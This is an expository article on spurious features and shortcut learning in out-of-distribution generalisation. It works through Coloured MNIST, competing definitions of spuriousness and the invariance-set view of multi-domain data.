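# Spurious features in out-of-distribution generalisation: what they are and how they are identified

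## What are domains, features and shortcuts?

Out-of-distribution generalisation means predicting well on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. Machine-learning models often fail at this. In the usual example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a model can do well on them by detecting the grass. In often-cited images from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), a commercial image-recognition service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and not cow. Grass is a *spurious* feature in the rough sense that it predicts the label in some of the places where the model has to work but not in others. Researchers have also given the word several more precise meanings, which do not all agree. A spurious feature that a trained model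 relies on is a *shortcut*.

Beery and colleagues went on to measure the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The background hardly changes between pictures from the same camera, but differs completely between cameras. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those locations and on pictures from nine new ones. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones, although the region was the same and the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these rates to 8% and 20%, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. The scenery around the animal therefore can't explain the whole difference, and lighting, camera angle and background left inside the crop presumably contribute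 too. These results are for classifiers from 2018, but the photographs are still in use. *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with pictures from the Serengeti to test recognition across regions.

Shortcuts can be hard to notice. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Because a hospital's pneumonia rate indicates how likely its patients are to have the disease, recognising the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia fairly well.

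### The learning problem

A *domain*, called an *environment* in many papers, is a joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. For example, the scans and diagnoses from one hospital make up a domain, as do the pictures from one camera trap and their animal labels. Pᵉ(X, Y) denotes the distribution in domain e, and the variable E records which domain a case comes from. Two domains can differ in the distribution of inputs, P(X), in the distribution of labels given inputs, P(Y | X), or in both.

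*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes a problem in which the learner receives labelled examples from several training domains and must produce one predictor f for a new domain from which it has seen no data. If it had unlabelled inputs from that domain, the problem would be the easier one of domain adaptation. Without data from the new domain, the learner has to assume that something about the training domains carries over. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call every such assumption untestable, and they point out that ordinary training also makes one, which is that training and test examples come from the same distribution.

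The risk Rᵉ(f) is the average loss of a predictor f in domain e. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) judge a predictor by its largest risk over a set of domains, most of them unseen. The title is also the name of their training method, which looks for a representation on which the same classifier is the best choice in every training domain. A milder standard treats domains as random draws from a wider distribution and asks for a low average risk. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) see little point in this standard when a benchmark has only three or four training domains, since so few can hardly represent a distribution of domains, and they also use the worst case.

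Ordinary training uses *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which pools the n training cases without recording which domain each came from and picks the f with the lowest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures the error on a single case.

Arjovsky and colleagues use photographs of cows to explain what is lost when researchers pool data from different sources. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. Comparing the two collections reveals that the link between cows and green varies, but once they are shuffled together, we can see only that the link is strong. Researchers often shuffle data on purpose. The training and test sets of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, contain carefully matched mixtures of writers, and the matching destroyed the evidence of what stays the same from one writer to the next.

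### Representations as groupings

A *feature* is any function of the input. In a photograph, the average greenness and the presence of horns are both features, though neither can be read from a single pixel. A *representation* Φ(X) is the function of the input that a predictor computes first. A classifier w then makes the prediction from Φ(x) alone, so f(x) = w(Φ(x)). In a neural network, w is often the last layer and Φ is everything before it.

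Φ sorts inputs into groups. Two inputs are in the same group when Φ has the same value for both, and w must then give both the same prediction. The representation discards whatever varies within a group. If a cow on grass and the same cow on sand are in the same group, no classifier on top of Φ can use the ground. Nagarajan and colleagues likewise define a predictor as indifferent to the spurious part of an input if changing only that part leaves the output the same.

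Only the grouping matters, since w can undo any renaming of the groups. One grouping is *finer* than another if it splits some of the other's groups and never combines cases from two of them. The finest representation keeps the whole input, while the coarsest puts every case in one group, so w can predict only from the base rate.

The worked example below needs one more notion. Two features X1 and X2 are *conditionally independent* given Y if, for a fixed label, the value of one carries no further information about the other:

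P(X1, X2 given Y) = P(X1 given Y) × P(X2 given Y).

Two features can be correlated across a whole dataset even if they are independent within each class. In a set of cow and camel images, the colour of the ground may be unrelated to the animal's outline among cows alone, and also among camels alone. Across the whole set, however, horns tend to appear with grass and humps with sand.

### Two features and three domains

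Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the problem to two binary inputs. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, X1 ("shape"), agrees with Y 75% of the time in every domain. The second input, X2 ("colour"), agrees with Y 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. Shape and colour are independent given Y.

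The four possible inputs can be grouped in fifteen ways. Φ = X1 groups them by shape and ignores colour, while Φ = X2 does the reverse. The pair (X1, X2) keeps all four inputs separate. The product X1·X2, which depends only on whether shape and colour agree, is also a feature, but it is useless on its own because Y is +1 half the time in either group.

A predictor that uses only colour is 90%, 80% and 10% accurate in the three domains, while one that uses only shape is 75% accurate in each. Colour and shape are conditionally independent given the label, so the odds from each multiply. When the shape is +1, the label is three times as likely to be +1 as −1. A colour of +1 multiplies those odds by 9 in the first training domain, by 4 in the second, and by 1/9 in the test domain. If both features are +1, the odds of a +1 label are therefore 27 to 1, 12 to 1 and 1 to 3, which are probabilities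 of about 0.96, 0.92 and 0.25. The best prediction for the same input is +1 in both training domains and −1 in the test domain.

| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Both, pooled | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of colour alone | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Accuracy of shape alone | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| P(Y = +1 given shape +1, colour +1) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| P(Y = +1 given shape +1, colour −1) | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.96 |

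Suppose a model is trained by ERM on equal numbers of cases from the two training domains. In the pooled data, colour agrees with the label in 85% of cases and shape in 75%. The two features disagree in 32.5% of cases, made up of 21.25% where colour is right and 11.25% where shape is right. The rule with the fewest errors therefore follows colour whenever the two disagree. It predicts the same labels as colour alone, and shape affects only how confident the prediction is. Kamath and colleagues give the outputs under squared loss as 0.89 when both features are +1 and −0.31 when shape is +1 and colour is −1, so the output always has the same sign as colour.

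In the test domain this predictor is wrong 90% of the time. Its loss, on the scale that Kamath and colleagues use, is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the best predictor from shape alone and 0.5 for one that always outputs zero, favouring neither class. The training domains don't reveal this failure. On new examples from them, colour would again be ten percentage points more accurate than shape, so the usual check on held-out data would lead to choosing the wrong model.

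### The benchmark behind the numbers

The proportions come from Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built to test their method. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which gives the 75% in the example. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched the final label at the example's rates. Kamath and colleagues' version derives shape from the label instead of the label from the digit, but the proportions are the same.

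A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained by ERM scored 87.4% in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain, both a little above the calculated 85% and 10%. No rule can average more than 85% on fresh cases from the two training domains, so the network had presumably memorised some of the flipped labels. It also seems to have still used shape to some extent, since it scored above 10% in the test domain. A network trained the same way on images without colour scored 73.0% in the test domain.

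Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included Coloured MNIST in DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets for comparing methods, in which each domain is held out in turn. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that ERM scores 71.7% on Coloured MNIST with the 90% domain held out, 72.9% with the 80% domain held out, and 10.0% with the reversed domain held out. The two-feature arithmetic explains this pattern. With the 90% domain held out, the training pool combines the 80% and reversed domains, and colour agrees with the label in 45% of examples. With the 80% domain held out, the figure is 50%. In both cases colour is little or no help in predicting the label, so ERM relies on shape, because it uses whichever feature predicts best in the training pool.

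More recent work finds the same failure. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) plots the internal representation of an ERM-trained network on this task, and the images form two clusters by colour, almost regardless of digit shape. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, report that ERM and five established alternatives all score around 10% in the reversed domain. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the name covers several set-ups. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025), for example, uses a variant in which colour and label have a 99% correlation in training.

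Colored MNIST is artificial in two ways. First, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, it is the only one of the seven DomainBed datasets in which the domain changes the relationship between images and labels. In the other six, the domain mostly changes the images. Second, a quarter of its labels are flipped, so shape predicts the label only moderately well and using colour reduces training error. In photographs of animals, by contrast, shape is usually enough to identify a cow. But models can learn shortcuts without this label noise. Nagarajan and colleagues show that ERM can rely on a background feature even when shape predicts the label perfectly, and they trace this to geometric and statistical skews that the spurious correlation creates in the training data.

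### What singles out colour?

Colour is clearly the feature to drop in the example because the features are named "shape" and "colour" and the table has a column for the test domain. Without those names and that column, all we know from the pooled data is that one feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and another agrees 85% of the time. The same pool could have come from a setting where the first feature reverses in the test domain and the second stays reliable.

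Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network learned to classify by position. Classifying by shape would have fitted the training set equally well, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in the training set indicated which rule the researchers intended.

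Records of which domain each case came from show that colour drops from 90% to 80% while shape stays at 75%. But a ten-point drop is far from a reversal, and a feature that is stable across two domains may not be stable in a third. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim argue that a valid inference about an unseen domain must rest on causal mechanisms that stay the same, and that the training data alone cannot identify which ones do. We still need to explain what rule makes colour the feature to drop, and whether a learner could have worked this out from data alone.

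## What have people meant by calling a feature spurious?

Most definitions of *spurious* make colour a feature to drop in the two-feature example, but for different reasons. They also differ on shape and on many features in real data.

### Association without causation

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or from a third variable, rather than from a causal link between the two variables. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) traces this usage to Herbert Simon's 1954 work, and *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) cites Judea Pearl for it. The usual test for causation is to imagine an intervention. If changing one variable while leaving everything else alone would change another, the first is a cause of the second.

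Bell and Wang illustrate this with tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the phase of the moon, so they vary together, but altering the tide would not change how bright the night is. The correlation is therefore spurious in the statistical sense. It is also stable, so someone could predict the tide reasonably well by measuring the light.

In prediction, Eisenstein counts a feature as spurious if changing it would not change the label. Which features are spurious in the two-feature example depends on the process that generated the data. In Coloured MNIST, the digit determines the label, apart from random flips, and the label determines the colour. Repainting a digit would not change its label, but swapping a 3 for an 8 would, so only colour is spurious. In the version by Kamath and colleagues, the label comes first and produces both features. Changing either one would leave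 the label the same, so both are spurious. Eisenstein mentions that when the label is the cause, we can instead ask whether changing the label would change the feature. By that test, neither is spurious. Both versions contain each combination of shape, colour and label in the same proportions, so no amount of such data could show which answer is right.

The direction of causation can be just as unclear in real data. A film reviewer may have a rating in mind and write a review to match, or an annotator may read the review and then choose the rating.

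### Features that are informative on their own

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, define spurious correlations in language data without referring to causes. They start from the idea that understanding a sentence means combining its parts, so no single part should reveal the label. With two labels, this requires P(Y given Xᵢ) = 1/2 for every simple feature Xᵢ, such as the presence of a particular word. They call tasks with this property *competency problems* and count every departure from it as a spurious correlation.

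Gardner and colleagues use the word "amazing" in film reviews as their example. Reviews that contain it are mostly positive, but the word can also be sarcastic or negated, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to classify reviews accurately should use the word, but they object to treating this as evidence that the system understands language.

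They also give a simple model of how such correlations get into a dataset. Suppose that "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative examples, but the people collecting the data have probability r of throwing out any negative example that contains it. Among the remaining examples with the word, the positive share is 1/(2 − r), which is one half if r is 0 and two thirds if r is one half. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring the share back to one half, and only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

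By this standard, shape and colour are both spurious in the two-feature example, because each predicts the label on its own. The product X1·X2 is not, but it is useless by itself, so a model that avoided both shape and colour could only guess. The test can also miss an unstable feature. In an equal mix of the 90% and 10% domains, colour would not count as spurious, although its relation to the label reverses between the two.

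Eisenstein distinguishes two properties that this definition conflates. A feature is *informative* if knowing it changes the probability of the label. The label is *invariant* to a feature if changing the feature would not change the label. He imagines restaurant reviews in which pizza and sushi are equally common, and a number α between −1 and 1 sets the correlation between pizza and praise. A pizza review is positive with probability (1 + α)/2. The dish is informative whenever α differs from zero, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" doesn't make the review negative. This combination is the classical spurious correlation, and it is fragile because α could easily have the opposite sign among other diners. Colour behaves the same way in the running example, where α is 0.8 and 0.6 in the training domains and −0.8 in the test domain.

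Negation can produce the reverse case. Suppose that half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negated verb, as in "was not disappointing" and "was not great". Neither the verb nor the adjective is informative on its own, yet changing either would flip the sentiment. A dataset can thus pass Gardner and colleagues' test even though every word in it affects the sentiment. Eisenstein also points out that this requires an exact balance, which becomes less likely as the grammar grows. In practice nearly every word will be somewhat informative, and he concludes that telling which correlations are dangerous requires knowledge of the subject.

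Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that it is also hard to decide where to stop treating features as spurious. Their smallest example is a training set of four reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, so the set is balanced word by word. A model can still memorise the four pairs and then mislabel "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". If single words are suspect because context can change their meaning, so are pairs of words and longer phrases. But if every combination is balanced, a model can't learn anything about the labels from the data.

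Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that this balance would be desirable anyway. Someone asked who the president is, without being told the year, sensibly assumes the question is about the present. That assumption is wrong in some contexts, but a model trained never to make it would be less useful.

### What an analyst or an ideal dataset would rule out

Another approach is to let a person decide which features are spurious. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally defines a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". An analyst can check for this by editing the input. If changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" changes the predicted sentiment, the model depends on the cuisine. The paper formalises this kind of test as counterfactual invariance, which requires that the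 output would be the same whatever value the irrelevant factor had taken.

This makes the purpose of the model explicit. A model that reads digits should ignore colour, but a model that sorts the same images by ink colour should use it and ignore shape. Veitch and colleagues say that whether a dependence is spurious has to be judged for each application. This judgement can be difficult. In one of their examples, a model predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful, and its prediction changes when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!". Sentiment seems irrelevant to helpfulness, but enthusiastic customers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. Analysts can also only rule out features they have thought of, so someone who has never noticed the metal tokens on X-rays would not think to test for them.

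Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, define spurious features using an ideal data distribution rather than an analyst's judgement of a model. They first list attributes that could cause spurious correlations, such as the background of a photograph. In the ideal distribution, every combination of attribute and label is equally common, so there are as many cows on sand as on grass.

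They then look for the most economical representation that loses nothing about the label in this distribution. A representation T(X) is *sufficient* if, once we know T, the rest of the input says nothing more about Y:

P(Y given T(X), X) = P(Y given T(X)).

A sufficient representation T is *minimal* if it can be computed from every other sufficient representation, so it contains no unnecessary detail. Zhou and colleagues call the information in T robust. Another representation T′ contains spurious features if T does not determine it, that is, if the conditional entropy H(T′ | T) is above zero in the ideal distribution. For example, we can know that a picture shows a horse without knowing whether the horse is on a racetrack or a beach.

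In the two-feature example, if colour is on the list and is balanced against the label, colour agrees with the label half the time, and the probability that Y is +1 is 0.75 or 0.25 depending only on shape. Shape is then the minimal sufficient representation. Because shape carries no information about colour, a representation that also keeps colour has one extra bit of entropy, so colour is spurious. If shape were listed and balanced instead, the same calculation would keep colour and discard shape. The mathematics defines precisely what it means to keep too much, but whoever writes the list decides which feature is spurious. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the ideal distribution is not available in practice.

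Their definition also counts some features as spurious even if they never correlated with the label. For example, a representation that records the number of clouds in each picture contains a spurious feature, because T does not determine that number.

### A relation that changes between domains

Under the remaining definition, a feature is spurious if its relation to the label differs between domains. Arjovsky and colleagues use the word in roughly this way, for correlations they do not expect to hold in the future as they did in the past. By this definition, colour is spurious in the two-feature example and shape is not. Using it does not require specifying which feature causes what, or which one matters.

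This definition and the causal one differ on symptoms. Suppose that a disease causes fever in 80% of the people who have it, that 10% of other patients also have a fever, and that half the patients at every hospital have the disease. A feverish patient then has the disease with probability 0.89 at every hospital. Bringing down the fever doesn't cure the disease, so fever is not a cause of it, and the correlation is spurious by the intervention test. It isn't spurious by the comparison of domains, because it is the same at every hospital, and a diagnostic model would be much worse without it. This stability depends partly on the hospitals having similar patients. Where only one patient in ten has the disease, a feverish patient has it with probability 0.47, although the disease causes fever just as often. A precise definition therefore has to specify which relation must stay the same, such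 as the probability of disease given fever or the probability of fever given disease.

The opposite disagreement arises when a real cause has different effects in different places. Suppose that smoking causes a lung disease, especially in people who have worked with asbestos. At a hospital beside a shipyard, 30% of smokers might have the disease, compared with 10% at a hospital elsewhere. Smoking is a cause in both places, but its relation to the label changes, so a comparison of domains would classify it as spurious. Veitch and colleagues note that when a cause interacts with a hidden factor in this way, the cause's relation to the label can differ in every domain. If the hospitals also record exposure to asbestos, smoking and asbestos together may predict the disease equally well everywhere. Testing features one at a time is therefore too simple, because a feature that is unreliable alone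 may be reliable when used with another.

| A feature is spurious if... | Colour | Shape | Fever | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| changing it would not change the label | Yes | Depends on how the data arose | Yes | No |
| it is informative on its own | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| an analyst thinks it shouldn't matter | Yes, for reading digits | No, for reading digits | No, for diagnosis | No, for diagnosis |
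| it adds to the minimal sufficient representation of balanced data | Yes, if colour is on the list | No, unless shape is on the list | No, unless fever is on the list | No, unless smoking is on the list |
| its relation to the label changes between domains | Yes | No | No, if disease rates are equal | Yes, taken alone |

### How researchers use the word

Bell and Wang studied which of these ideas machine-learning researchers rely on. They searched for papers mentioning spurious correlations, spurious features or shortcuts, read 65 closely to develop categories, and then applied them to another 222. Only 12 of the 287 papers, or 4%, used a causal definition. The rest mostly judged a correlation by what it did to a model or its users, using what Bell and Wang call *pragmatic frames*. They found four such frames, and a paper could use more than one.

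The most common criterion was *generalisability*, used in 126 papers, which makes a correlation spurious if it fails on new data. *Relevance*, used in 104 papers, makes a feature spurious if it has nothing to do with the task. *Harmfulness*, used in 80, applies to features that lead to unfair or damaging predictions. *Human-likeness*, used in another 53, applies to features that a person wouldn't use. Someone could object to the pneumonia classifier's use of metal tokens on all four grounds, because a token indicates something different at a new hospital, it isn't part of the lung, a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient, and no doctor would look at it.

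The frames can also conflict. Online abuse is often directed at minority groups, so a mention of such a group predicts that a post is toxic. Bell and Wang describe this correlation as true and stable, but it is still harmful, because a filter that uses it will remove innocent posts in which people describe themselves as gay or lesbian. Human-likeness is a doubtful standard for a medical system that is supposed to outperform doctors. Relevance depends on the labels available. In one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, a person poses with a fish, and the label is "tench". The person is irrelevant only because the benchmark uses a single label per image and has none for anglers.

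Bell and Wang's main complaint about generalisability is that authors seldom say which new data they mean. No correlation holds in every conceivable distribution, so every feature would be spurious if it had to generalise to all of them. The counts only describe how papers explain their concerns, and a paper that never defines spuriousness causally may still use a method that rests on causal assumptions. Still, the low figure for causal definitions suggests that readers shouldn't assume the word has its statistical meaning in a machine-learning paper.

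### Present in the data, used by the model

Some of these definitions describe data and others describe models. The informal definition by Veitch and colleagues concerns what a model depends on, while the definition by Gardner and colleagues can be applied to a dataset before anyone trains a model. This distinction is useful because a dataset can contain a spurious feature that a model ignores.

Gardner and colleagues found that a very large number of words, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", were correlated with a label in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). They then gave a trained language model one-word inputs and compared its predictions for strongly and weakly correlated words. The strongly correlated words raised the average probability of the associated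 label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On a second dataset, RTE, with a different model, the one class they report rose by only 2.2 points. One-word inputs are unlike anything in normal use, so these figures show that the models had learned the correlations, but not how many ordinary predictions depend on them.

Nagarajan and colleagues give an example where the best classifier by a common standard ignores the spurious feature completely. The shape feature equals the label, which is +1 or −1, and colour agrees with the label with a probability between one half and one. The data lie at the four corners of a rectangle. A *max-margin* classifier, which draws the line that stays as far as possible from the nearest points on either side, separates these corners by shape alone, however strongly colour correlates with the label.

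Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a classifier's weights in small steps and approaches this solution very slowly. In the early steps, all the examples affect the weights about equally, and since colour is usually right, its weight grows. Later steps correct this, but they get smaller as the training loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues derive a formula for the ratio of the weight on colour to the weight on shape after training time t. When colour is right 90% of the time, the formula gives a ratio of about 0.17 at t = 1,000 and still about 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. They call this effect a *statistical skew*.

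Real images also have a *geometric skew*, which can make even the max-margin classifier use colour. The more examples there are, the larger the weights a classifier needs to separate them all by shape with the required margin. It can use smaller weights if it relies on colour for the majority of examples, where colour is right, and on shape for the few exceptions. Let ρ be the size of the weights needed to separate only the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If colour takes the values +1 and −1, its weight is at least 1 − 2√ρ. When ρ is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the colour of an example moves the classifier's output by at least 1.2. That is enough to push an example with the minimum margin of 1 onto the wrong side.

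### Failures with no spurious correlation

In these cases, the skews come from a correlation between colour and label, and they explain why a model uses a spurious feature that it doesn't need. Models can also fail on new data without any such correlation, and calling every failure spurious would hide the difference between these two kinds of failure.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe a borderline case. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs without regard to the label, making almost all of the training images bluish and about 20 of them greenish. When all the test images were greenish, accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. Subtracting the green channel from the blue gives a copy of the picture in a bluish image and a negative of it in a greenish one. Some function of that difference predicts the label in most of the training images but is misleading in the test images. Since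 a feature can be any function of the input, that function is a spurious feature, even though tint alone does not predict the label and nobody would notice the feature by looking at the images.

In another experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, the added feature really does carry no information about the label. They drew a line in one colour channel of every training image, whatever its label, and made the line brighter in the test images. Accuracy dropped by at least 27 percentage points. The channel also held a faint copy of the picture, which made it useful for classification, so the network put weight on it and the brighter line then disturbed the output. When they removed the copy and kept the line, the change in brightness did not reduce accuracy.

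*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network can fail out of distribution even if the useful and useless parts of the input are completely separate. In the paper's model, an input is a sum of core features, whose signs predict the label perfectly, and background features, whose strengths are independent of the label. Background strengths lie between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 in the test domain. A small neural network trained in the standard way learns to classify the training distribution well, but it also learns the background features and fails when their strengths become negative.

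The cause is the network's ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Examples that leave a unit at zero don't change its weights, so a unit that responds mostly to one class learns mostly from that class. It picks up the average background of those examples together with the core features. In a linear network, both classes affect every weight and their backgrounds cancel out, and Zhang and colleagues prove that such networks do not have the problem.

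Zhang and colleagues suspect that this effect, which they call *feature contamination*, matters more in practice than spurious correlation. Their evidence comes from training new networks to copy the internal representations of large pretrained models that cope well with unfamiliar images. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar data, but on the datasets based on ImageNet they closed only about half the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the originals. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the shortfall, because a copy and its original should share them. But a copy could learn its own shortcuts for predicting the original's output, and these would also work only on familiar images. The researchers' proof that contamination can happen is stronger than their experimental evidence that it happens often.

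In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the background carries no information about the label in either domain. The background changes between domains but its relation to the label doesn't, so searching for features with an unstable relation to the label would not find it.

### What data from several domains can test

When the data record which domain each case came from, comparing domains is still the most direct way to test whether a feature is spurious. With 1,000 cases from each training domain, the standard error of the difference between colour's two accuracies is about 1.6 percentage points, so a drop from 90% to 80% is very unlikely to be chance. Shape would show no such difference. Applying the causal definition requires an experiment or an assumption about how the data arose, because the same proportions fit more than one causal explanation. The analyst's judgement and the list of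 attributes that Zhou and colleagues balance both come from outside the data. A single pooled dataset is enough to test whether a feature is informative, but by that test shape counts as spurious along with colour.

Comparing a relation across domains doesn't explain why it changes. The comparison can lead us to reject a real cause, such as smoking, if the data leave out whatever modifies its effect. It also doesn't rule out a correlation that is unfair but equally strong in every domain, like the one between minority groups and toxic posts. The result applies only to the domains compared.

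## How does the answer depend on the set of domains?

In the two-feature example, we rejected colour because its figure dropped from 90% to 80% between the two training domains. If its figure had been 90% in both, colour would have passed along with shape. We can see how the result depends on the domains by listing every representation that passes.

### The invariance set

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, call this list the *invariance set*. For a set of domains D, it contains every representation Φ that makes the label independent of the domain:

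I(D) = {Φ : Y is independent of E given Φ(X)}.

Once we know which group Φ puts a case in, the case's domain gives us no further information about its label. Kamath and colleagues instead use the criterion behind invariant risk minimisation, which requires the same classifier to be best in every domain. With squared or logistic loss, this means the average label within a group is the same in every domain where the group occurs. With only two labels, the average determines the probability of each label, so the two definitions agree.

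Comparing domains is informative only about groups that occur in more than one of them. Suppose every hospital puts its own metal token on its X-rays, and Φ keeps the token. No group then contains scans from two hospitals, so there is nothing to compare and Φ passes, even though the token is what allowed the pneumonia classifier to recognise hospitals. Kamath and colleagues cite a similar case in which the training domains barely overlapped. A representation could memorise those domains, and it did no better than ERM on distant ones.

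The definition also concerns exact probabilities, which samples only approximate. Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling noise by letting shape agree with the label 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% of the time in three domains. An idealised version of invariant risk minimisation then found only one invariant predictor, which always outputs zero. Comparisons between real domains therefore have to allow for differences due to chance.

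Adding domains can only shrink the invariance set. Suppose D′ contains every domain in D and perhaps some others.

If P(Y given Φ) is the same in every domain of D′, it is the same in every domain of D. Therefore, I(D′) ⊆ I(D).

Adding a domain can therefore make a stable feature unstable, but never the reverse. Smoking may still be useful together with asbestos exposure, but the pair is a different representation, and smoking alone remains unstable.

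One domain where a feature's relation to the label changes is enough to reject the feature, but no number of domains where the relation holds proves that it will always hold. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) uses the term *validation environment* for a domain where the relation differs from the one in training, and treats finding such a domain as sufficient reason to reject the feature. The paper also takes a test that finds no difference as a sign that ordinary training has already found the causal features. This second inference is much weaker, because the relation may still change in an untested domain.

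### Two features in four sets of domains

The two-feature example has only four inputs, so we can check all fifteen ways of grouping them. Each pair of percentages in the table shows how often shape and colour each agree with the label in one domain.

| Domains (shape, colour) | Groupings in the invariance set | Useful features left |
|---|---|---|
| (75%, 90%) everywhere | All fifteen | Shape and colour |
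| (75%, 90%) and (75%, 80%) | Shape; the product; everything in one group | Shape |
| (75%, 90%) and (65%, 90%) | Colour; the product; everything in one group | Colour |
| (75%, 90%), (75%, 80%) and (65%, 90%) | The product; everything in one group | None |

If the percentages are the same in every domain, neither feature is spurious, and a model that ignored colour would lose 15 points of accuracy without gaining anything. If how often colour agrees with the label varies across domains, colour is spurious and shape is not. Adding the original test domain, where colour agrees only 10% of the time, does not change this. If shape's agreement varies instead, shape is spurious and colour is not.

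The last row shows a drawback of requiring exact invariance. Colour is right at least 80% of the time in all three domains, and shape at least 65%, but both fail the comparison because a feature's reliability can't vary at all, even if it never reverses. The groupings that remain predict no better than chance, so a model that used colour anyway would have better worst-case accuracy in this set of domains.

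A new domain can also remove a representation from the invariance set even if each input predicts the label exactly as before. Liu and colleagues claim that the set stays the same as long as its most informative member keeps its relation to the label in the new domain, but their proof assumes what it is meant to prove, and there is a counterexample. In the first row of the table, the pair (shape, colour) passes. Suppose we add a domain in which each of the four inputs predicts the label as before, but shape and colour match in 50% of cases instead of 70%. The pair still passes. When shape is +1, however, the probability of a +1 label is 0.96 if colour matches and 0.25 if it doesn't. The average over these cases is 0.75 with the old mix and 0.61 with the new one, so shape alone no longer passes.

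### What has to stay the same?

The invariance set requires P(Y given Φ) to be the same in every domain. Researchers also call a representation invariant if P(Φ) is the same in every domain, so that each group makes up the same share of cases, or if P(Φ given Y) is the same, so that each group makes up the same share of each class. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021) contrasts methods that match the distribution of features with methods that hold the label's relation to the features constant. Both approaches are still in use. *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on features with the same distribution in every domain.

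These criteria can classify the same feature differently, as the last two did with fever when disease rates differed. Suppose shape agrees with the label for 75% of positive cases and 75% of negative cases in two domains, but positives make up 50% of the first domain and 20% of the second. In both domains, a shape of +1 triples the odds of a positive label. In the first, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75. In the second, they rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 0.43, so the best guess is "negative" whatever the shape. The proportion of cases with shape +1 also falls, from 50% to 35%, leaving only P(Φ given Y) unchanged.

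Colour in the original example, by contrast, is +1 in half the cases in all three domains, including the one where its relation to the label reverses, so a check on P(Φ) alone would not detect the reversal.

Domains can also share only P(Y given Φ). For example, the probability of a positive label could stay at 0.75 when shape is +1 and 0.25 when it is −1, while the proportion of cases with shape +1 rises from 50% to 80%. Positives then make up 65% of the domain. The proportion with shape +1 rises from 75% to 92% among positives and from 25% to 57% among negatives.

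| | Same P(Φ)? | Same P(Φ given Y)? | Same P(Y given Φ)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, original example | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour, original example | Yes | No | No |
| Shape, when positives fall from 50% to 20% | No | Yes | No |
| Shape, when +1 becomes more common but predicts as before | No | No | Yes |

The connection between the criteria is that the joint distribution of Φ and Y can be factored in two ways:

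P(Φ) × P(Y given Φ) = P(Y) × P(Φ given Y).

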